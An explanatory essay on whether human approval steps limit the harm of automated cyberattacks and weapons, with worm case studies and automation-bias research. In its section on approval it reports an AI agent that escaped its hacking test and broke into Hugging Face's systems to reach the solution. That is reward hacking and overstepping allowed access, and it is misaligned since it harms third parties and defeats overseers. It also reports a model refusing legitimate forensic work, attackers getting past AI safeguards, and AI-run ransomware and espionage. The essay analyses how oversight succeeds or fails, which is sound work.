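# Does keeping a human in the loop limit the harm of automated attacks?

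## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop of an automated attack?

A human in the loop is a person whose approval an automated system needs before it can take a given action. The phrase comes from engineering. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues against the term in *The End of the Loop*, finds it in a review M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA in 1965, which divided control systems into those with a person inside and those without. Lawmakers have since required a human in the loop for many kinds of software. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite a count of more than forty government policies that require human oversight of algorithms or human involvement in their decisions. Governments, armies and AI companies use the same requirement for systems that attack people or computers.

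Offensive automation means software or weapons that carry out steps of an attack without a person performing each one. Automated hacking and automated weapons have separate histories and experts, but both raise the worry that machines may act faster and more often than the people responsible for them can follow.

Breaking into a computer starts from a vulnerability, a weakness in the system, or in the procedures and controls around it, that an attacker could use. This is roughly the definition in *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, and it covers careless office habits as well as faulty code. An exploit is the code, data or string of commands that takes advantage of the weakness, usually to gain access that the attacker should not have. *Exploit*, from the engineers' association IEEE, also treats the vulnerability as the flaw and the exploit as the means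 of using it. An intrusion is the break-in itself, and NIST's *intrusion* entry also counts failed attempts, as long as the intruder had no authorization. The same commands are therefore not an intrusion when typed by someone the owner has hired to test the system's security.

Hackers have long automated parts of their work with tools that, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026), follow fixed rules and give much the same output on every run. They can now also use AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives everyday examples of such steps, like fetching information from a website or clicking a button on a user's behalf. In hacking, a person names the goal and the agent picks the steps. Happe and colleagues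 compare building an agent to teaching students how to hack, whereas an older, purpose-built exploit was made for one specific weakness. They also record the first documented case of an AI model carrying out an entire ransomware operation, in which attackers lock up a victim's data and demand payment, in July 2026.

The most automated weapons are autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. This is close to the Pentagon's definition. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) emphasizes that sensor readings, rather than a person's choice, determine what the weapon hits. Many weapons automate less. Some steer themselves to a target that a person has picked, and others only display a suggestion on a screen.

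### In, on and out of the loop

In 2012 Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three categories by what the person does, and DiNapoli quotes its definitions. People have since applied the three labels to software.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot take the action until a person approves it. The Altius, a drone from the US defence company Anduril, reportedly finds a possible target by itself, and then an operator decides whether to engage or abort. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* takes this account from a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the car brakes and speeds up with the traffic, and the driver steps in if something looks wrong. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves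 or supervises what the system does. Israel's Harpy drone could already hunt down and destroy enemy radar transmitters this way in the early 1990s.

The difference between having a human in the loop and on the loop is clear if the person falls asleep. An in-the-loop system stops at its approval gate, the point where it must wait for a decision, while an on-the-loop system continues without a response. This difference matters a great deal when the system runs overnight or works faster than anyone can read.

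A weapon can move between these labels depending on how its operators use it. The C-RAM, an air-defence system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, can run with a human in, on or out of the loop "depending on the preference of the operator", writes Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, in the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can fly a whole mission itself, but crews in the field have reportedly kept it under tighter control. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on what it is technically able to do by itself and partly on "the choice to let it do so".

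The same AI agent can also be run with more or less human involvement. Feng and colleagues describe five ways to run one imaginary agent with the same model, tools and request, from a helper that leaves all the planning to its user to a worker whose user only observes. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, describe in *Separating Capability from Permission* how the company gave a real data-engineering agent less freedom than its abilities would have allowed. They compare it to an employee who could do the job alone but still has to ask first.

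Capability limits how much autonomy a system can have. Nobody can run a weapon without a human in the loop if it cannot find a target. Within that limit, people choose how much control to keep, and they can change that choice later. This is easy to miss because, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out, most measurements of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on a hacking test shows what an agent could do if someone let it, but not who must approve its actions first.

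Where the loop begins and ends is harder to define. Suppose a fighter pilot judges that a radar track is hostile and fires an AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The missile then flies to the area, switches on its own radar and works out its own interception. *Principles into Practice*, a teaching card on military ethics, treats the launch and the guidance as separate loops, with a human only in the first. But according to DiNapoli, the former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

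Suppose someone tells an agent to get into a company's network, approves its plan, and leaves while it takes several hundred steps. That person was in the loop only for the plan. "Human in the loop" doesn't have a definite meaning unless we specify which action has to wait for a person's approval.

The term also sets no standard for the person's involvement, which DiNapoli counts among its main faults. Crootof and colleagues deliberately define it to include somebody who rubber-stamps every decision, while other scholars want to reserve it for "meaningful" involvement. The looser definition is more realistic for judging a rule, because a law or company policy that requires a person doesn't ensure that the person pays attention.

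### Who holds the approval

At least four different parties may hold the power of approval in an automated attack, and they want different things. People tend to picture the human in the loop as a conscientious official.

The human in the loop can be the attacker's own operator. In the 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's model Claude, the people approving steps worked for the spies. Such an operator knows the target and the purpose, and sees whatever the agent reports back. They have good reason to stop a step that will probably fail, alert the defenders or wreck the data they want to steal, but no reason to stop the theft itself, which is their goal.

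An authorised security tester may use the same software as an attacker. Penetration testing means breaking into a system to find and exploit real weaknesses before an attacker does. The tester has the owner's permission, whereas NIST's glossary defines a hacker as an "unauthorized user". Testers want to find weaknesses without disrupting the client's business. They also know which systems the client has agreed to have tested, so they have reason to refuse any action outside that scope and any reckless action within it. Happe and colleagues warn that even a routine network scan can have catastrophic effects on a power plant's sensitive equipment. But once testers hand a task to the agent, they can't see many of its steps, even with interactive tools that act only when the user asks.

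Soldiers and commanders routinely approve harm. They want to destroy enemy targets, but they are accountable for harm to civilians and their own side, so they have reason to refuse a strike if the target is misidentified, bystanders are present, or the law forbids it. One of the examples Crootof and colleagues give of a human in the loop is a commander who decides not to engage a target that an algorithm recommended. Often the commander can see only a sensor image and the recommendation, and the image may be out of date by the time the weapon hits. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could then adjust their flight after losing the radio link and pick out targets with their own computer vision.

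The company supplying the AI seldom approves single steps. It decides who gets access and what its models refuse, and software does most of the checking. It wants paying customers but no part in a crime, so it is the only one of the four with a standing reason to refuse an attack that the person at the keyboard wants. The company can monitor what a user sends to the model and what comes back, but it cannot be sure whether the target's owner has agreed to the attack.

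AI companies' safeguards make mistakes in both directions. Happe and colleagues conclude from the companies' own abuse reports that attackers can get past the safeguards. They also describe the aftermath of a break-in at Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Its staff wanted an AI model's help with the forensic work, but the model they preferred refused on security grounds, so they had to switch to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, the company that made it can't see what they do with it or stop them.

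### Harm the approver wants and harm the approver would refuse

An AI agent had caused that break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agent's hacking skills, and instead of solving the exercise, the agent got out of its test environment and broke into the infrastructure that held the solution. Nobody had asked it to do this, and a careful person asked beforehand whether the agent could enter another company's systems would have said no.

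Unintended harm is harm that a careful approver would refuse if they saw it coming. Intended harm is harm that a willing operator approves, such as the theft of the files they were after. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, makes a similar distinction between malicious use and malfunction, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The same damage can be either kind, depending on the approver. A security tester would not want to crash a hospital server, but an extortionist might do it deliberately.

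Happe and colleagues conclude from this that keeping a human in the loop is "a safety measure, not a security one", because it allows well-meaning operators to prevent accidents but a malicious operator can simply approve the attack. This is hard to dispute when the attacker controls the approval step. It doesn't rule out an approval step that someone else controls, such as the AI company, and it doesn't much address operators who are neither careful nor malicious. For example, an extortionist who never meant to take down a clinic that shares a network with the intended victim might see the warning and approve the attack anyway. The harm is then partly intended, and whether the approval step prevents it depends on the operator's scruples.

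### An upper limit or friction

An approval rule could reduce harm in two ways. It might set an upper limit on the damage an attack can do while people follow the rule. Or it might add friction, making each action slower or more expensive without limiting the total damage.

An approval gate in an automated attack works like the PIN on a prepaid card. If a thief steals a card that holds 500 dollars, the owner can lose at most 500 dollars. Having to enter the PIN at every shop slows down a thief who knows it but doesn't reduce that maximum, while a thief who doesn't know the PIN can't spend the money. Similarly, the gate only slows an attacker who holds the approval, but it can stop one who needs approval from someone else.

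Crootof and colleagues list friction, or slowing a system down, among the useful jobs a human in the loop can do, because they attribute many algorithmic harms to speed. One of their examples is high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell far faster than people can, and a regulator could slow them by requiring a person to approve each trade. Slowing an attack likewise gives defenders more time to notice it and remove the intruder, but if they don't use that time, the attacker still gets everything later.

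For any rule that puts a person into an automated attack, we need to know whether it keeps the damage below some level or makes the same damage slower and more expensive to cause. There is no reason to expect the same answer for a security tester and a thief, or for a gun that fires only if a person approves and one that fires unless a person objects.

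## When does an approval step cap the damage, and when does it only slow it?

An approval step limits the total damage of an attack only if two other things have limits: how many actions people approve, and how much harm can follow from each approval. If people approve N actions and none of them can do more harm than h, then

total harm ≤ N × h

The harm per approval, h, is the most damage that one approval can lead to. Ten 500-dollar prepaid cards, for example, can cost their owner at most 5,000 dollars. A limit like this would hold even if the reviewer approved everything, because it doesn't depend on anybody's judgement.

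Reviewers' working time limits N. If k reviewers each work for a time T and spend a time t on each decision, they can decide on at most kT/t actions, so

N ≤ kT/t

Suppose a company has two reviewers who must approve each action an AI agent takes. Each works eight hours a day and spends two minutes per decision, so together they review 480 actions a day. If no action can do more than 1,000 dollars of damage, the company can't lose more than 480,000 dollars a day, even if the reviewers approve everything.

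But that limit is per day, and an attack can last for months. After thirty working days, the same two people could have approved 14,400 actions, and the maximum harm would be $14.4 million. If nobody fixes T, the approval step is only friction, because it limits just the speed of the attack. An attacker who employs the reviewers can also raise that speed by hiring more of them. Working time caps the total harm only when something outside the attacker's control ends the attack, such as defenders finding the intruder within a week.

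### What the reviewers catch

Reviewers will also refuse some actions. Let b be the share of actions that are bad, and c the catch rate, which is the share of those bad actions that a reviewer refuses. If n actions reach the reviewers, then on average

n × b × (1 − c)

bad actions get through. Suppose that 5% of the company's 480 actions are bad, which makes 24, and that the reviewers catch 60% of them. They stop about 14 and let about 10 through. The 60% is invented, and a real figure would have to come from experiments on people. The table keeps the share of bad actions at 5% and varies the rest.

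| Arrangement | Actions decided per day | Bad actions | Catch rate | Bad actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, two minutes each | 480 | 24 | 60% | about 10 |
| Two reviewers, one minute each | 960 | 48 | 60% | about 19 |
| Two reviewers, one minute each, missing more | 960 | 48 | 40% | about 29 |
| Four reviewers, two minutes each | 960 | 48 | 60% | about 19 |
| Four reviewers in pairs, both must approve | 480 | 24 | 84% | about 4 |

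Halving the time per review doubles the number of bad actions that get through, even if reviewers catch the same share, because they see twice as many. To keep the number at ten, they would have to catch 80% of the bad actions with half the time for each decision. Hiring two more reviewers also doubles the number that get through if the company uses them to review more actions.

Extra reviewers do reduce the harm if two people check each action and either can block it. If each reviewer misses 40% of bad actions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of them. But mistakes are often related. If both reviewers read the same summary from the agent, and the agent left out the dangerous part, they will probably both approve.

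These results are averages, and they count actions rather than dollars. The ten actions that get through might be trivial, or they might include the worst of the 24. Even with a catch rate of 99%, one missed action can do as much damage as h allows. When the approver wants the harm, the catch rate is zero, and only N and h limit the damage.

### What a real upper limit needs

An approval step can be relied on to cap the damage if all of the following are true:

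1. Nothing seriously harmful happens before the approval gate.
2. The harm per approval has a limit.
3. The reviewer can understand the action and is willing to refuse it.
4. Silence means stop.
5. The number of approvals has a limit.

If N and h both have known limits, so does the total, however poor the reviewer's judgement is. But for most actions on a computer network nobody can calculate h in advance. People rely on the reviewer to recognise the actions for which it is too large, and that judgement is often the only thing that keeps h down.

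An approval step can come too late to cap the damage, because it covers only the actions on a list and everything else runs without approval. Happe and colleagues, for example, warn about network scans in power plants, which a designer might well leave off the list because a scan only gathers information. Secrets are compromised as soon as an attacker reads them, so requiring approval to delete files doesn't protect a company from a spy who only wants to read the files.

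Harm per approval grows when people approve in bulk. An operator who approves an agent's 300-step plan all at once gives one approval instead of 300, but that approval allows about 300 times as much harm, so the total stays the same. An "always allow" button is worse, because one click approves every later action of that kind, and the operator can't know how many there will be.

A reviewer may approve a harmful command because they don't know enough about the system it affects. They may read the command correctly, for example, but not know that the server it restarts also runs a clinic's appointment system. A reviewer may also understand the harm and approve the command anyway, because they want the harm or because their manager counts how many actions they get through in a day.

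If the system goes ahead whenever nobody answers within a minute, the number of actions no longer depends on the reviewers' time, and kT/t stops being a limit. Designers can have good reasons for such a rule, because waiting for a person can itself do harm. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* gives the example of a smart power grid that may need to cut off a hacked substation within milliseconds, before failures spread, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. Defenders face this problem more than attackers do, since a pause in an attack seldom hurts the victim, though it doesn't undo what the attacker has already changed.

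Only a budget, such as fifty per operation, or an end date limits the number of approvals. Without either, an attack that runs twice as long can do twice the damage even if everybody follows the rule. A budget can also backfire, because an operator who is running out of approvals has a reason to ask for ones that each cover more.

### Harm from steps that each look harmless

Suppose an agent that looks after a company's computers asks to move a database to a new disk. Next it asks to keep the company's backups for less time, and a month later it asks to erase the old disk. An administrator might approve any of these requests as routine. But if part of the data never reached the new disk, and the backups that contained it have expired, erasing the old disk destroys the only copy.

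The formula for total harm still works here only if h takes the earlier approvals into account. Erasing the old disk is harmless while the backups exist but disastrous once they are gone. To work out h, a reviewer needs to know what the agent has already done and what state it has left the system in, as well as what it is requesting. Adding reviewers can make this worse, because one person may approve the change to the backups and another the erasure, without either seeing both requests.

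Government hacking has the same difficulty. Adams, Aitel and colleagues point out in *Responsible Cyber Offense* (2021) that intruders often get into a network and move around it in the same way, and with the same tools, whether they have come to read files or destroy them. The difference may appear only when they start copying data out or causing damage, and even damage can mislead, since a careless spy may break things by accident.

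Adams and colleagues write about governments misreading each other's operations, but an approver who sees one step at a time has similarly limited information. For instance, an AI company that checks a customer's requests may see nothing suspicious until the attack is nearly complete.

An approval step just before the final action can help if that action is destructive, because a reviewer can see that a request to wipe a hundred servers would do damage. It helps less against spying, where the final action is copying files, because people routinely copy files for ordinary reasons.

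### One approval, thousands of machines

A worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help, is the hardest test of whether harm per approval has a limit. Somebody decides once to release it, so N is 1, and h is all the harm the worm does afterwards.

That harm is roughly the number of machines the worm reaches multiplied by the damage on each. The number of machines is very hard to predict because, until the worm runs out of computers it can infect, a small error in the estimated rate of spread leads to a large error in the total. If every copy makes two new copies in each round of spreading, the tenth round produces 1,024 new copies, compared with 59,049 if every copy makes three.

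In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm to demonstrate how weak security was on computer networks, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction. He wanted the worm to spread widely but use little computing time. He knew that several copies could crash a machine, so the worm checked whether a computer already had one. If it did, the worm copied itself anyway only one time in seven. But Morris underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer, and the copies piled up.

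Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at MIT. The first reports came in at nine that evening, according to GAO (1989), the US Congress's audit office, and by early the next morning the worm had infected thousands of computers. Morris soon realised that it was spreading much faster than he had expected. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was clogged and the message didn't get through until it was too late.

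Morris was watching the worm, knew how to stop it and wanted to, but couldn't because his instructions had to travel over the network it had overloaded. Many sites disconnected from the internet to protect themselves. GAO says this worked in the short run but made it harder for them to receive the repairs.

Nobody knows exactly how far the worm spread. Press accounts said it infected about 6,000 of the little over 60,000 computers then on the internet. Somebody reportedly got that number by taking MIT's estimate that 10% of its own machines were infected and applying it to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The Second Circuit gives an estimated cost of $200 to more than $53,000 per installation, mostly in lost staff time if the two large government sites in GAO's report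 are typical.

The worm destroyed no files, and experts had removed it from most sites after two days. GAO's experts thought that a slightly different version could have erased files. Releasing that version would have looked the same to anyone approving it, but a single approval would have led to far more harm.

NotPetya did that kind of damage in June 2017. It encrypted the data on about 200,000 computers and made it useless, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018). In February 2018, the White House blamed the Russian military for the attack, called it "reckless and indiscriminate", and said it had caused billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas. The Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, and ports closed around the world, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The malware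 also hit the food company Mondelez and government computers in several countries.

It is unclear how much of this damage the attackers wanted. Axios cites an estimate from the security firm ESET that 80% of it was in Ukraine, and the White House saw the attack as part of a Russian effort to destabilise that country. If both are right, most of the harm was intended, but a reviewer who shared that aim might still have objected to the harm elsewhere if they had foreseen it. Shutting a Danish company's ports did not obviously weaken Ukraine, and it gave other governments a reason to blame Russia publicly.

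People chose to release both worms, which then did their damage without further human involvement. An approval step before release could have prevented all of that damage if someone had refused. Requiring a second signature or a week of deliberation would have made refusal more likely, but neither would have capped the damage once someone approved the release.

Requiring a person to approve every new infection would limit a worm's spread. The two reviewers in the invented company, at 480 decisions a day, would need twelve and a half days to approve 6,000 machines and well over a year to approve 200,000. The Morris worm, by comparison, infected thousands of machines overnight. But no attacker would accept such a rule voluntarily, since the appeal of a worm is that it spreads without waiting for anyone.

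### Stuxnet's built-in limits

The makers of Stuxnet, the self-spreading worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, tried to limit its harm in advance. They could hardly have relied on supervising it from outside at the critical moment. The security company Symantec, which analysed the worm, thought the computers it needed to reach probably had no outgoing internet connection.

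Instead, the makers put restrictions into the program. Its sabotage targeted a specific industrial control system, which ordinary office computers did not have. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. The version that Symantec examined also would not infect anything new after 24 June 2012.

Stuxnet still spread much further than its target. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60% were in Iran. Symantec traced the 12,000 infections in its samples back to ten initial infections at five organisations. It describes the infections beyond the target as probable "collateral damage", but also suggests that the attackers may have accepted them in order to reach a computer with no network connection.

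The worm's limit of three infections per USB stick did not cap the total, because it did not limit the number of sticks. Its end date limited how long it could run, but still left it two more years to spread after it was discovered.

Stuxnet's restriction on damage seems to have worked much better than its restriction on spread. Rowe, in *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons*, estimates its collateral damage at $2.9 million, or about $29 for each of the 100,000 infected computers Symantec counted. NotPetya reached about twice as many machines, and Maersk's loss alone was roughly a hundred times Rowe's figure for all of Stuxnet's collateral damage. These are rough estimates made in different ways, but the different methods are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

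Some people treat Stuxnet's spread as a sign that its makers had lost control. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that fears about the unintended consequences of cyberattacks may be exaggerated, because new technologies often cause outsized fears, and that the effects may be temporary. Rowe's figure gives some support to this calmer view of Stuxnet. I would not extend the view to worms in general, because NotPetya had a similar reach and did billions of dollars of damage.

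### Proposed rules for code that spreads by itself

Several proposals for responsible state hacking try to reduce the harm a tool can do after its release. Adams and colleagues want governments to "constrain automation" by building worms that have clear boundaries on where they can go, check their surroundings to avoid running on prohibited targets, and have a kill switch that their operators can use at any time. They conclude that "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm". They also want governments to test their tools on copies of real networks first, require political authorisation for operations, and log what operators do.

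Boundaries limit the number of machines a worm reaches, and target checks limit the damage on each. Both reduce h directly. The kill switch is less dependable because it needs a person on the loop and a working connection. Morris's message got stuck on a clogged network, and a stop command could not have reached a copy of Stuxnet on an isolated computer.

Adams and colleagues support their case with two espionage campaigns. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian hackers hid a secret way in, called a backdoor, inside widely used software and could have entered thousands of organisations. They picked a small number and disabled almost all the other backdoors without using them. The Chinese operatives behind a campaign against Microsoft Exchange servers put backdoors with easily guessed passwords on any vulnerable server they could find, which left tens of thousands of networks exposed to ransomware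 gangs. Both campaigns reached far more systems than the spies needed, but the Russians, after gaining access, made a separate decision about where to use it.

Adams and colleagues think a ban on whole categories of hacking would fail, since no government would give up a powerful way in without reason to believe its rivals would do the same. Governments have more reason to accept rules against reckless methods, because they would give up less and outsiders can often check compliance afterwards. Symantec, for instance, found Stuxnet's end date by reading its code. Adams and colleagues admit that their proposal won't improve blatantly dangerous behaviour in the near term.

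*Eight rules for “civilian hackers” during war*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, is stricter. Under its rules, hackers must not use malware that spreads automatically and damages military and civilian objects indiscriminately. Anyone planning an attack on a military target must first research its effects, including unintended ones, and must stop if they don't understand the possible consequences. The requirement to stop would have been useful in Morris's case.

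These rules restate existing law, but they apply only in armed conflict. The ICRC's definition of an attack also leaves out operations that only gain unauthorised access to information. A worm that collects information but damages nothing could therefore spread widely without violating the rule on indiscriminate damage.

Other proposals have similar aims. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations*, from the think tank interface, lists "Lacking or Losing Operational Control" as a red flag for state operations. Haataja's paper for the Australian Army, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, recommends that states limit the spread and indiscriminate effects of autonomous cyber tools even where the law is uncertain. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage*, by Raymond, Conti and colleagues, a team that includes staff of West Point and US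 Cyber Command, proposes control measures for military malware. Armed forces have their own reasons to want such limits, since a weapon that spreads unpredictably may hit them or their allies.

These proposals still require someone to decide whether to release the code, and they try to reduce the harm it can do afterward, mostly through technical limits. None of them depends on a person approving each infection. Whoever decides whether to release the code must still judge whether the limits will work on networks they have never seen. Testing helps, but Adams and colleagues concede that it is not infallible.

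## Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

An approval step can catch a dangerous action only if the reviewer notices the problem. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how well people do this, first in flight simulators and later with doctors and army cadets. People caught about a third of the machine's mistakes in some experiments and about nine tenths in others.

### Automation bias and related problems

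Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves a bad request on the system's advice. An error of omission is missing something because the machine didn't flag it, as when a reviewer never looks at an action that the system didn't mark as risky.

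Complacency is a failure to keep watching. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This is mainly a danger for a human on the loop. Someone who supervises a hacking agent while answering email may miss an error they could easily have recognised, because they are looking at another screen.

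People can also lose track of what state a system is in, which psychologists call a loss of situation awareness. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes how this leaves people unprepared when the machine hands control back to them. If an agent stops and its supervisor has to take over, the supervisor may not know which computers the agent has entered or what it has changed there, even if they have never accepted bad advice.

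*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why good engineering can make these problems worse. Bainbridge, a psychologist writing about factories and cockpits, argued that designers who think the operator is unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator then has to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, after months of little practice. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone taking over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have time to do that.

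Watching the machine isn't easy either. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" for the operator to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

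I think this last argument doesn't hold for many attacks. It holds when a computer weighs more information than a person could in the time available, but a reviewer doesn't need to be better at hacking than an agent to see that the agent is about to attack the wrong company.

### The flight-simulator experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who didn't in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka also describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid was good but not perfect, and told everyone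 that the gauges were always right.

The students dealt with 100 events in a little over an hour. The aid failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed 41% of those six, compared with 3% for students without it, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). On six other occasions the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed it 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

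That would be a catch rate of about 35% for an approval gate. If the reviewers in the invented company did no better, about 16 of the 24 bad actions each day would get through, rather than 10.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it gave wrong advice more often also tended to follow less of it. Still, believing that the aid made mistakes was not enough to make most students check the gauge at the right moment.

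Students did perform better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 without it. The aid improved their performance on the 88 events that it got right, but made it much worse on the 12 that it got wrong. Medical decision aids have a similar record. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a review focused on healthcare, found that most research shows better performance overall but often overlooks the new errors that the aids introduce. This trade is worthwhile if all mistakes do about the same harm, but not for an approval step, where the reviewer is there to stop the few actions that the machine gets wrong.

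Professionals make these mistakes too. In another of the group's tests, pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators would show a real fire. Aviation Today reports that virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway, though they later wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Habit may explain part of this, since pilots train to react quickly to fire warnings. But in a study by other researchers, only 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

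Experience helps people notice the machine's errors, but only somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

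### What training, accountability and a second person changed

Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" next to every recommendation. The students also received different training. Some learned that they could check the recommendations, some learned that they had to, and some learned about automation bias, including both kinds of error and how to avoid them.

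Only the lesson on automation bias clearly helped. Students who had it followed 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations on average, compared with 3.84 for those with the ordinary training. That raises the catch rate from 36% to 57%, a large improvement for a simple measure, but the lesson didn't reduce errors of omission at all. The "Verify" label, the instruction to check everything and the second person had no significant effect on either kind of error. This suggests that a warning next to the approve button may not make people read the request.

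The result for pairs is harder to apply. The pairs did far worse than two independent reviewers should, but the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Only the first student could press the buttons, so the second could speak up but not block anything. The experiment shows that a busy colleague adds little, but it is weak evidence about a rule that requires two people to approve.

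In *Automation bias* (a cockpit study, not Goddard's review of the same title), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but that may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. An employer probably can't create that feeling by adding a sentence to a policy. The pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there, so a reviewer's honest account of why they approved something may be wrong.

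*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* lists training about the bias, prompts to verify and exposure to the machine's failures among measures that have had little success. These findings give less reason for optimism about remedies than Skitka's result for training. The paper also describes people who opened the information that would have shown them the computer was wrong, and still made the mistake. A log showing that a reviewer opened the right file therefore doesn't prove that they took it in.

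### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People get worse at catching a machine's errors as the machine becomes more accurate. The prescribing paper notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so a doctor is even less likely to notice when the system fails.

Each of the two reviewers in the invented company decides on 240 actions a day. If 5% are bad, each reviewer sees 12 bad actions a day, or about one every 40 minutes. If the company buys a better agent and only one action in 1,000 is bad, each reviewer sees a bad one about every four working days. Checking still takes the same effort each time, but approving without looking gives the right result 999 times out of 1,000. A reviewer who stops checking may go for weeks without any sign that this was a mistake.

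Suppose the catch rate then falls from 60% to 10%. The company is still much safer than before, because about one bad action gets through every two days instead of ten a day. But the reviewers now stop only about one bad action a month, for sixteen combined hours of work a day, and their employer will probably start to question whether they are needed. And if the agent's rare mistakes are also its worst ones, the drop in bad actions overstates the drop in harm.

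Planting fake bad requests might keep reviewers alert. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's rate of failure, because operators would stop trusting it. But it might be good for someone approving dangerous actions to trust the machine a little less, provided the planted requests can't do any damage.

Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems should "fail obviously". AI language models often don't, because a wrong answer can sound as fluent and confident as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* says this plausibly makes automation bias more likely, but found no studies that tested this directly. There is evidence that the bias occurs with these models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias when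 it was wrong.

### Would soldiers simply defer?

Critics of military AI worry that officers under pressure will approve whatever the computer recommends. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to study how people respond to this kind of advice.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to look. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice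 was correct or incorrect at random.

People changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, how often they switched depended somewhat on their knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who had done well in the practice rounds also switched less.

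The advice was sometimes right, so switching wasn't always a mistake. Participants also had good reason to doubt themselves, because on average they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than chance. The survey is therefore better evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of who is misled by it.

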